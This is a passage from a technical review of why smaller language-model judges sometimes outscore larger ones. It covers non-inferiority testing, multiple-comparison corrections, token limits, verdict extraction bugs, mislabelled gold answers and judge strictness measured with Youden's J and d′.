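Grayzel used a non-inferiority test to check whether the cheap judge could plausibly be worse by more than a chosen margin, here 5 points. The judge passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies above −5. GPT-OSS's difference from Opus was +2.0 points (−2.0 to +6.0), and DeepSeek's was +0.5 (−3.5 to +4.5). Both passed, as did the majority vote. All three also passed against Gemini, and the results held when Grayzel resampled whole problems. Gemma was measurably worse than Opus, by 6.0 points (3.0 to 9.5).

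The interval would have had to lie entirely above zero to show that GPT-OSS was better than Opus. The test supports only the conclusion that any deficit is probably under 5 points. This is still more informative than finding no significant difference in an ordinary test, because almost any two judges will produce that result if the sample is small enough. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample widens the interval, which makes it harder for the cheap judge to pass. The conclusion depends on the 5-point margin, which means ten more wrong verdicts in 200. That may be acceptable in a pilot study but not in marking an exam.

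The ranking of the cheap judges was unstable. GPT-OSS led DeepSeek by 1.5 points in the first run on 200 proofs, but DeepSeek led by 3.1 points on all 1,000. Grayzel takes this as evidence that 200 proofs are too few to separate the best judges. But the sample was only part of the problem, because on the same 200 proofs GPT-OSS led in two of the four runs and DeepSeek in the other two. GPT-OSS scored between 82.9% and 87.5%, with its highest score in the first run. That run put it two points ahead of Opus, but its four-run average puts it half a point behind.

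Some of this variation is ordinary randomness in the models' output. Some may come from the service Grayzel used to run the open models, which sends each request to one of several hosting companies. DeepSeek's requests went to ten hosts, and its scores varied most, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A single host handled about 93% of Gemma's requests, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Three models are too few to establish the cause. Opus and Gemini ran only once, so their variation is unknown.

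Grayzel expected a majority vote of the cheap judges to be the safest choice, but on the first 200 proofs it scored below GPT-OSS alone. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof looked better. Grayzel noticed this during the analysis and then predicted in writing that the strict rule would win on the 600 unused proofs. Instead, the two rules tied at 87.3%, and DeepSeek alone scored 87.8%. In both sets, the strict rule passed fewer bad proofs than the majority vote but also fewer good ones. On the 600 proofs, experts had passed 86% of the proofs that the strict rule passed, compared with 78% for the majority vote, but the strict rule passed only 78% of the good proofs, compared with 92%. The strict rule also varied least between runs.

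The ranking changed again on a second test set, ProofBench, which has 435 proofs for 145 problems. Gemma went from worst to best of the three by Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), and DeepSeek went from best to worst. This makes the case for cheap judges as a group stronger than the case for any one of them. The case for the group also applies mainly to pass-or-fail grading with a reference solution. The frontier judges' grades followed the experts' ranking of the 200 proofs more closely than the cheap judges' grades did, and the ten-point gap that Naik and colleagues found came from judges working without a reference.

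### Many comparisons

When researchers compare many pairs of judges, they should expect some reversals by chance. Suppose the larger judge's true accuracy is one percentage point higher in each of 20 pairs. Both judges in a pair grade the same 500 items, and on 10% of the items exactly one of them is correct. The smaller judge will score higher about 22% of the time, or in about four of the 20 pairs. If someone publishes only those four, readers will wrongly think that the smaller judges are better.

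Even if each pair of judges is tested for significance, a significant lead can still be due to chance. In 20 independent comparisons between equally good judges, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant.

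All of these methods should cover every comparison the researchers made, including those left out of the paper. This requires a larger sample. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons among five open models and found that a Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of items needed. Even without the correction, the test sets were too small to reliably detect any of the seven gaps of two points or less.

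### Haiku's lead on SAGE

Haiku 5.5's 1.8-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 on SAGE is a reversal of this size. Vals AI resamples whole student submissions and reports standard errors of several points for each subject score, but it doesn't give exact figures. If the standard error were 3 points in each of the three subjects, for example, the overall score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points under SAGE's subject weights. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models has about the same standard error, so the 95% interval for Haiku's lead would run from about −1.8 to +5.4 points.

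The number of comparisons further weakens the case. The leaderboard's 30 models form 435 pairs, and this pair attracts attention because its order is surprising. The scores do not show that Haiku is the better grader. Under the same assumption, however, the 90% interval starts at about −1.2, so Haiku would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. That may be enough for a buyer to choose Haiku, since it costs a tenth as much to run.

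### Reversals too large for chance

Some of Qwen3-4B's leads are much harder to attribute to chance. On GSM-Plus in SLMJury, with the ten-token limit, it gave 694 more correct verdicts than Qwen3-8B. The published scores do not include b and c, but b + c cannot exceed the two models' combined errors, about 1,650. If the verdicts are independent, the lead is therefore at least 694/√1,650, or about 17 standard errors.

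The verdicts are not fully independent, because GSM-Plus contains eight versions of each original problem and two candidates answered every version. In the worst case, all 16 verdicts on a problem would be perfectly correlated, which would make the standard error four times as large. The lead would still be 4.3 standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction for the study's 51 short-budget comparisons in mathematics requires 3.3. The same worst-case calculation gives 2.3 for Qwen3-4B's lead over the 14B model and 2.2 for Phi-4-mini's lead over Phi-4 on MATH. Those two leads are probably real as well, since the worst case is unlikely, but the published totals are not enough to prove it.

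JudgeBoard's results are less certain. Qwen3-4B's 41-verdict lead over the 8B model is at least 2.2 standard errors, which is significant alone but might not be after correcting for all 54 comparisons. Qwen3-4B's seven-verdict lead over the 14B model would be significant only if the two models differed on no more than nine of the 500 answers, which is very unlikely.

A statistically significant lead would probably recur on new items of the same kind under the same grading procedure, but it may still come from the procedure rather than from better grading.

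## Can output format, token limits or answer extraction put the smaller model ahead?

Output format, token limits and answer extraction can each put the smaller model ahead. The token limit has the clearest effect. In SLMJury, changing it reversed the order of Phi-4 and the much smaller Phi-4-mini on all three mathematical data sets. Unreadable verdicts have severely lowered some judges' scores in other studies, but they explain none of SLMJury's main reversals. Wrong gold labels are harder to detect because they make a judge's correct verdicts look like mistakes.

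### Missing, truncated and misread verdicts

An unreadable verdict earns no credit. If a judge is right on a share a of the items and a random share f of its verdicts are unreadable, it scores a(1 − f). Suppose the larger of two judges is right 90% of the time and the smaller one 85%, and all of the smaller judge's verdicts are readable. The larger judge loses its lead once 5.6% of its verdicts are unreadable.

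Failure rates can be much higher than that. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary between runs, the program failed to read about 24% of one judge's verdicts but read almost all of the other's. The first judge often wrote so much before its verdict that it hit the 4,096-token limit. The researchers then used schema-constrained decoding, which forces the output into a fixed form, here with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict. The failures fell to about zero, although the explanation still came first.

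Judges that always reason before answering fail completely under a tight token limit. With ten tokens, Phi-4-Reasoning would have scored about zero, below the smallest model in SLMJury, so Laddha and colleagues tested it and two similar judges only with the long token budget.

A correctly formatted reply may not contain a usable verdict. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), a Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters graded code comments. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 60% of its replies in Polish and 80% in Dutch were correctly formatted but empty, so a check of the format alone would miss them.

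The program can also find a verdict and misread it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a program that searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every rejection as an acceptance. A bug like this makes a careful judge look the same as one that accepts everything. The first run reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted and none incorrect for a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had already seen wrong answers in the transcripts.

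Larger models do not always produce output that is easier for a program to read. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a pattern-matching program failed to find the answer in a model's reply to a multiple-choice question. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the program failed on 4.9% of replies from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model and 21.2% of replies from the 70-billion-parameter one. With Gemma 3, the failure rate fell from 12.5% at 1 billion parameters to 3.6% at 27 billion. The replies tested were answers to questions, but similar programs extract verdicts from judges' replies.

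The usual signs of these problems are a higher share of missing verdicts for one judge, many outputs that end exactly at the token limit, or an impossible count, such as no rejections. An evaluator can test for them by raising the limit or adding a separate verdict field, running both judges again and reading a sample of outputs by hand. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) set its limits by measuring output lengths. It allowed 16 tokens for a bare score and 512 for a score with reasoning, which was enough for at least 99% of outputs. Fewer than 3% of each judge's scores were unreadable.

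If some failures remain, researchers can report a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdict after the safety policy was reworded. One judge, Gemini Flash, returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons, so the study gave one rate that excluded these cases and a worst-case rate that included them. The same approach works for accuracy. If a program can read 76% of a judge's verdicts and 90% of those are right, the judge's accuracy over all items lies between 68% and 92%. When two judges' ranges overlap, researchers cannot tell from them which judge is more accurate.

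Missing verdicts cannot explain the SLMJury reversals because, if anything, they put the smaller judges at a disadvantage. With a ten-token limit, the program found a verdict in at least 99.99% of the outputs from each Qwen2.5 judge. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it found one in all of Phi-4's outputs and in 99.84% of Phi-4-mini's. The few judges that lost more than 1% of their verdicts were all small. For example, LLaMA 3.2 1B lost 6% with the ten-token limit, and Qwen3-0.6B lost 5% with the 8,192-token limit.

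### Too little or too much room to reason

A judge can return a readable verdict even when the token limit gave it too little or too much room to reason. Running every judge on the same items at several limits reveals this problem if the ranking changes with the limit. SLMJury uses two limits, and the table shows how much they matter.

| Data set | Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
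| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.43% | 85.54% |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 69.00% | 79.95% |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.84% | 85.94% |
| GSM8K | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 98.22% | 98.33% |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 (14B) | 98.45% | 97.54% |
| GSM-Plus | Phi-4-mini | 95.33% | 96.18% |
| GSM-Plus | Phi-4 | 96.98% | 90.32% |
| MATH | Phi-4-mini | 93.33% | 90.85% |
| MATH | Phi-4 | 92.12% | 91.89% |

On ARC-Easy, larger Qwen2.5 judges were less accurate when limited to ten tokens. The 7B model trailed the 1.5B model by 17.6 points with that limit but led it by 0.4 points with the long budget, although the 3B model remained well behind both. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 85.1%, the candidates' average accuracy, so none of these scores is impressive. With ten tokens, the 7B model got 39% of its verdicts wrong, but only 15% of the answers were wrong, so it must have rejected at least 28% of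 the correct answers.

A higher token limit had the opposite effect on Phi-4. With ten tokens, it led Phi-4-mini on GSM-Plus by 1.65 points, but with 8,192 tokens it trailed by 5.86 points, or more than 1,200 verdicts. On MATH, however, the higher limit put Phi-4 ahead.

The same pattern appears across the study. The long budget triples the number of reversals in mathematics but lowers it in the other subjects, from 21 to 13 of 85 comparisons. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number in those other subjects falls from 11 to 3.

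Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. In mathematics, the judge often only has to match two numbers, so reasoning adds little and gives the judge a chance to make mistakes. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus when it had room to reason. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. In these cases, it followed the candidate's steps and accepted the result. This explanation is plausible for one judge, but they do not report a similar analysis for Phi-4.

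The two settings also use different prompts. For the Qwen3 judges, the long setting turns on a built-in reasoning mode and samples tokens partly at random. Laddha and colleagues tested no limit between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so the best limit may lie in between.

It is fairer to compare the judges with each at its better setting. On the mathematical sets, this gives the same three reversals as the ten-token results: Qwen3-4B beats the 8B and 14B models on GSM-Plus, and Phi-4-mini beats Phi-4 on MATH. The token budget therefore does not explain all of Qwen3-4B's success. With the long budget, its lead over the 8B model on GSM-Plus shrinks from 3.29 to 1.55 points, which is still sizeable. Its lead over the 14B model falls from 1.54 points to 0.04, or about eight verdicts out of 21,104. As with Grayzel's choice of cheap judges, researchers should choose each judge's setting on one set of items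 and compare the judges on another.

### When reasoning helps

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found a large benefit from reasoning. It tested the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3 on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. Each judge ran with its reasoning mode on and off, and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the reasoning category.

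| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Computation with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.53% | 70.32% | 4.3 times as much |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.79% | 86.92% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.06% | 96.08% | 2.5 times |

When every judge uses the same setting, the larger model always wins, both here and in the three other categories (chat, difficult chat and safety). Comparing judges with different settings can make the smaller model look better, since the 1.7B model with reasoning beats the 4B model without it by almost ten points.

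SLMJury and this study probably have different results for reasoning because their judges had different tasks. In mathematics, SLMJury's judges had a reference solution, while the judges in the table had to work out which response was better without one. When Jayarao and colleagues added a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 4B model's score without reasoning rose from 77.06% to 85.65%. The reference thus partly substituted for reasoning, although it came from a model and could be wrong. The reference did not help the 0.6B model, whose score stayed near 50%.

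Unequal settings may also explain why OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, an open model from 2025, outscored GPT-5.4, the company's newer and presumably larger commercial model, on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-oss scored 85.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.2%, a difference of about 15 pairs out of 350. Their list of settings shows that they switched off reasoning for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-oss. They suppressed reasoning in several models to make the judges comparable and to keep reasoning from using up the output limit, but doing so made the comparison between these two models unequal.

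The two models scored almost the same on MT-Bench (83.3% for GPT-oss and 83.6% for GPT-5.4), where the labels record people's preferences. This fits the idea that reasoning gave GPT-oss its advantage on the harder problems of JudgeBench. One way to test this would be to rerun GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and a token limit high enough for it to finish. Even that would not isolate the effect of size, because the models belong to different generations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are more closely related, and both ran with reasoning off. In that comparison, the larger model scored 81.2% and the smaller 69.6%.

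### How programs check mathematical answers

A program that makes gold labels extracts the candidate's final answer, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares it with the reference. Suppose a candidate on MATH answers 1/2 and the reference is 0.5. SLMJury's program first takes the contents of the last box in the solution, counting brackets to keep the whole fraction. It then removes spaces and standardises the notation. The two answers still differ as text, so the program evaluates the fraction, gets 0.5 and finds a match. For harder cases, it uses algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

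The steps for GSM8K and GSM-Plus are simpler. The program removes currency signs, commas, percent signs and units, converts the rest to a number and allows a relative difference of one part in a billion. So 50% becomes 50 and does not match 0.5, and an answer of 0.33 for 1/3 is marked wrong. The published steps do not include evaluating fractions, so 1/2 may also fail to match 0.5. Some GSM-Plus problems contain fractions, which makes these mismatches more likely.

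Programs of this kind seldom accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems from four mathematical data sets. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. Such programs may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, for example, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. The checkers also rejected correct answers more often when the candidate was a stronger model. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect for this test, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

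In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The most common causes of wrongful rejection were words in the answer or the reference, and differences in formatting or in notation (such as an interval in place of an inequality). The candidate had written about a million answers, so the checker wrongly rejected roughly 9% of the total.

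Checkers do much worse on problems with complicated answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three checkers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to verify. The checkers accepted 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct answers.

A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was at least 10,000. They report that changing only the extraction method can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

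A token limit can cut off a candidate's solution before it reaches the checker. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), this happened to 65% of the answers to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The checker may not detect the truncation. If SLMJury's program finds no marked answer to a GSM8K problem, it takes the last number in the text, which may be an intermediate result. The program found an answer in 100% of the GSM8K solutions, but some of them may still have been incomplete.

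On MATH, the program found no answer in about 350 of the 10,000 solutions. SLMJury's appendix says in one place that the program labels these solutions incorrect and in another that the researchers left them out. The published number of verdicts matches the full set, which suggests that these solutions were included. With ten tokens, Phi-4-mini leads Phi-4 on MATH by about 120 verdicts, so how these solutions were treated could decide which model scores higher.

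### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

When the program wrongly rejects a correct answer, a judge that accepts the answer loses credit, while a weaker judge that also rejects it gains credit. In an invented example, the program labels ten correct answers as incorrect because they are in a different form from the reference.

| Answers | Program's label | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|
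| 70 correct, in the same form as the reference | Correct | Accepts all 70 | Accepts all 70 |
| 10 correct, in a different form | Incorrect | Accepts all 10 | Rejects all 10 |
| 20 wrong | Incorrect | Rejects 18 | Rejects 18 |
| **True accuracy** | | **98%** | **88%** |
| **Measured accuracy** | | **88%** | **98%** |

In general, let m be the share of items with wrong labels, and let k be the better judge's lead in accuracy on those items alone. Then

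measured lead = true lead − 2mk.

In the example, m is 0.1 and k is 1, so a true lead of 10 points becomes a deficit of 10 points. If the wrong labels are random, k is about the same as the true lead, so the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by about 1 − 2m, which is smaller but in the same direction. Wrong labels can therefore reverse a ranking only if the better judge is especially good on the items that the program misreads. This can easily happen in mathematics, where recognising equivalent answers is part of the skill.

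The formula also gives the minimum share of wrong labels needed to produce a reversal. Phi-4-mini leads Phi-4 by 5.86 points on GSM-Plus with the long budget, and wrong labels could account for that whole lead if they affected at least 2.9% of the answers. For Qwen3-4B's lead over the 8B model with the ten-token budget, the minimum is 1.6%. Both figures assume that the larger model was right on every mislabelled answer and the smaller one on none, so the real requirement would be higher. Checkers do make errors at such rates, but Laddha and colleagues did not measure their checker's error rate. They acknowledge only that it may misjudge a small fraction of answers because of formatting.

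### The 88% ceiling on school science

SLMJury's results on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge suggest that wrong labels may be common there. With the long budget, eight judges from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 87.2% and 88.3% on both sets. The judge only has to compare the candidate's choice of A, B, C or D with the reference. It is hard to see why a strong model would get this wrong one time in eight, or why a model with an eighth of its parameters would do so about as often.

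According to SLMJury's appendix, the program found an answer in at least 99.4% of each candidate's solutions on both sets, so missing answers cannot explain the smaller model's lead. But these rates do not show whether the program found the letter the candidate chose. The prompt did not tell candidates how to mark their answer on these sets. If the program finds no box or phrase such as "the answer is B", it tries looser rules, including one that takes the last letter from A to D, which could belong to an option the candidate was rejecting. One passage in the appendix describes a search from the end of the solution, but another describes taking the first letter.

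Two other results fit this explanation. Across all eight data sets, a vote among the three best-matched judges scored only 0.06 points higher than the best single judge. Laddha and colleagues conclude that strong judges make the same mistakes, but wrong labels would produce the same pattern. In the ten-token test, the top three judges made between 60% and 65% of their errors by accepting answers labelled incorrect. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to accept answers by default, but we would also expect it if the program misread correct answers.

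HellaSwag has a similar ceiling, with six strong judges scoring between 79.2% and 79.8% under the long budget. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the questions require, but the judges were given the correct letter. Mistakes in the original answer keys are an unlikely cause, since the program and the judges compared answers with the same key.

Wrong labels are therefore the most likely explanation for these ceilings, though nobody can confirm it from the published totals. If so, small differences near the ceiling mean very little. For example, Qwen3-1.7B beat the 14B model on ARC-Easy with the long budget by 0.57 points, or 27 of 4,752 verdicts.

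To find out, researchers should read by hand about a hundred of the answers on which strong judges from different families all contradict the label. If the program misread most of them, the researchers should correct the extraction rule, relabel the whole set and rescore every judge. They should also read a random sample of the answers on which the judges and the program agree, because a mistake they share won't show up as a disagreement.

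## Does a difference in strictness explain the result?

Strictness explains part of the gap in several cases where a smaller model outscores a larger one. A judge can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still score badly because it accepts or rejects too many answers. In JudgeBoard, adjusting for strictness removes more than half of Qwen3-4B's lead over the 8B model. On SAGE, one extra sentence in the prompt moved scores by up to 4.5 points, more than twice Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5.

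### Discrimination and the threshold

Signal-detection theory separates a judge's discrimination from its strictness. It assumes that the judge places each answer on a single scale of how correct it looks and accepts every answer above a threshold. Correct answers tend to land higher on the scale than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the groups, and strictness is the position of the threshold. Raising the threshold makes the judge reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones. A language model may contain no such scale, so the theory describes only the pattern of its verdicts.

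*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the standard formulas. Applied to a judge that accepts or rejects answers, they become

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

c = ½ × [z(TNR) − z(TPR)].

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The judge leans toward rejecting answers when c is positive and toward accepting them when c is negative. The formulas assume that both groups follow normal curves with the same spread.

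Youden's J is a simpler measure that needs no such assumption:

J = TPR + TNR − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The gap a judge measures between two candidates is J times the true gap. Class-balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order, as Collot and colleagues point out.

J still depends on strictness. Plotting the share of correct answers a judge accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as its threshold varies, gives the ROC curve. J is the height of one point on that curve above the diagonal, which represents guessing. Two judges with the same curve can therefore have different values of J if they use different thresholds.

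### How the metric can pick the winner

The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. Two judges grade the same items, of which 87% are correct and 13% contain an error.

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (TNR) | 85% | 75% |
| Correct work spared (TPR) | 92% | 98% |
| Plain accuracy | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.77 | 0.73 |
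| d′ (discrimination) | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| c (strictness) | −0.18 | −0.69 |

The large judge's plain accuracy is 0.87 × 98% + 0.13 × 75% = 95.0%, well above the small judge's. The small judge is two points ahead on class-balanced accuracy, which weights errors and correct work equally. The large judge is better at telling right from wrong, as measured by d′, but it is too lenient to do well on the class-balanced measure. If it were strict enough to accept only 92% of the correct work, as the small judge does, it would catch about 91% of the errors, compared with the small judge's 85%.

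Per 1,000 items, the small judge catches 13 more errors than the large judge and wrongly marks down 52 more pieces of correct work. It is the better choice only if missing an error is more than four times as bad as marking down correct work. Plain accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, while class-balanced accuracy weights a missed error 6.7 times as heavily, because correct items are 6.7 times as common here. If more than 37.5% of the items contained errors, the small judge would also have higher plain accuracy.

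Collot and colleagues make a good case for using class-balanced accuracy to choose a judge that will rank candidates. In each of 100,000 simulated rounds, they drew three judges with random error rates and five candidates, then picked a judge by its score on 800 labelled examples. They picked the judge that ranked the candidates best in 75.2% of rounds when they used class-balanced accuracy, and in 67.5% when they used plain accuracy. They drew the error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of the judges were worse than any a developer would consider, and the advantage may be different among real judges. Someone marking an exam has a different aim and should decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

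### Qwen3-4B at equal strictness

The same calculation helps explain Qwen3-4B's lead over the 8B model in JudgeBoard, which came almost entirely from rejecting more of the wrong answers (42.8% against 23.9%). The smaller model is far ahead on Youden's J (0.39 to 0.22) but only modestly ahead on d′ (1.63 to 1.44).

The 8B model fell behind the 4B model mainly because it was more lenient. It accepted 98.4% of the correct answers, while the 4B model accepted 96.5%. If the 8B model had been strict enough to accept only 96.5%, with its discrimination unchanged, it would have rejected about 36% of the wrong answers, and the 4B model's lead would have shrunk from 41 verdicts to about 17. The remaining difference in d′ is smaller than its standard error (about 0.27, if we treat the two models' verdicts as independent), so it could be chance. This explanation also fits the 8B model's win over the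 4B model when several copies of each debated and voted.

The larger lead on GSM-Plus in SLMJury is harder to analyse because the accuracy scores don't separate accepting wrong answers from rejecting correct ones. Laddha and colleagues describe errors by type only for their three best judges with the ten-token limit, and Qwen3-4B is not among them. The three judges accepted wrong answers and also rejected some correct MATH solutions with unusual notation or derivations.

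### Sonnet's excused errors on SAGE

Vals AI directly tested the effect of strictness on SAGE. Among the ten highest-scoring models, Sonnet 5.5 catches the fewest real errors, and only GLM 5.3 Flash deducts less often for correct work. In linear algebra, Sonnet noticed most of the errors it did not penalize but excused them as typos or ambiguities, so the problem there was its threshold for penalizing an error.

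Vals AI tried the extra sentence demanding strictness with five models on 545 tests, and it helped Sonnet most. The share of errors Sonnet caught rose by 11 percentage points, and it overtook GPT-6.1 Sol for first place among the five. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max also overtook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's score barely changed. Vals AI infers that Kimi K3 misses errors because it fails to detect them, in which case a stricter instruction would help little.

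The models gained because they caught more errors while wrongly penalizing only slightly more correct work. A pure change of threshold would produce the same pattern. In the illustration above, if the large judge moved its threshold to catch 86% of the errors instead of 75%, it would still accept 95% of the correct work. Its class-balanced accuracy would rise by four points, while its plain accuracy would fall by about one. A lenient judge can therefore move up SAGE's table by becoming stricter, without getting better at mathematics. Under SAGE's previous all-or-nothing rule, leniency raised scores, and a grader that never deducted anything scored 42%.

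The experiment shows that prompt wording can account for a gap as large as Haiku's lead. On the published table, Sonnet is 2.5 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 behind Haiku. Unless GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell, the added sentence raised Sonnet's score by more than it needed to pass Haiku's published score. But Haiku might gain from the same sentence, and Vals AI does not list Haiku among the models it reran. The sentence may also have made Sonnet check the work more carefully, which would improve its discrimination as well as make it stricter. The evidence about excused errors comes only from the small linear algebra set.

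*OSReward* (2026) provides a little independent evidence that Haiku models are strict. It tested judges on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Most judges accepted nearly everything, including failures, while a smaller group that included GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model caught more failures but rejected more successes. The task was different from grading mathematics, and the paper was published before Haiku 5.5's SAGE result, so it makes a strictness explanation only somewhat more plausible.

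### When a stricter prompt makes grading worse

Telling a judge to be strict helps only if it was too lenient. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested a "strict grader" instruction on two university computer-science exams. On the first, 570 students wrote code for a total of 35 points. Two people graded each submission, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Under a neutral prompt, 17 open models were off from the average human total by 2.9 to 7.5 points. Under the strict prompt, 14 of the 17 were off by at least 8 points, and three gave almost every student zero.

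The damage came from two sentences in the strict prompt, which told the judge to award the minimum defensible score and "never give partial credit" for code that did not run correctly. When the researchers changed the word "harsh" to "fair" but kept those sentences, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small still gave no usable grades. A judge's size did not reliably predict how badly the strict prompt affected it (rank correlation −0.21, p = 0.42).

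On the second exam, taken by 1,038 students, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better. Most models had marked too generously under the neutral prompt, so marking more harshly partly cancelled their bias. The models had not become better at grading, and the same instruction could make their marks much less accurate on another exam.

On the first exam, a larger model also graded less accurately than smaller ones from the same family. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder's average error was 5.68 points for the 7B version, 3.51 for the 14B and 7.49 for the 32B. The 32B model's marks were on average 7.35 points too low, so it must have under-marked nearly every student. Removing the reference solution from the prompt reduced its error by 3.12 points, which suggests that it was penalising students for departing from that solution. On the second exam, the 32B model was statistically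 tied for the best result. In this case, too much strictness on one exam explains the larger model's higher error better than weak grading in general.

Making judges more lenient can also help. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) added material from an earlier round of auditing and repair to the prompts of judges checking worked solutions from ProcessBench. The judges became more lenient but not detectably better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their class-balanced accuracy still rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the gain remained significant in six after correction for multiple comparisons. The judges had started out too strict, and a review of a sample of their original objections found that 82% were wrong.

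### Lenient and harsh judges of university proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, measured both kinds of mistake in grading proofs. They collected 272 problems from ten fields at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

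Seven judges, each from a different developer, graded the same proofs with two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while the course rubric penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The table gives the results for the course rubric, with J and d′ calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Plain accuracy | J | d′ |
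|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% | 0.512 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% | 0.546 | 1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% | 0.506 | 1.63 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% | 0.505 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% | 0.488 | 1.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% | 0.342 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% | 0.245 | 1.24 |

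All seven judges passed flawed proofs far more often than they failed sound ones. Gonzalez and colleagues compare this with a study from the National University of Singapore, whose judges also accepted most wrong answers. The first three judges distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones about equally well, and GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest J because it is the strictest of the three. DeepSeek-V3 has twice Llama 4 Maverick's J but only a slightly higher d′, so most of the difference in J comes from Maverick being more lenient. No two of the seven judges belong to the same model family, so these results cannot show whether strictness changes with size.

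A judge's pass rate is a poor guide to its quality. With the expert rubric, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, which was closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate. But it failed 12.3% of the sound proofs, the highest share of the seven judges, and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones. Its pass rate was close to the experts' partly because these two kinds of mistake offset each other.

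Strictness also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 points higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 points lower, perhaps because these judges took off points for unexplained routine steps that the experts accepted. A single instruction to be stricter would help in combinatorics but do harm in complex analysis.

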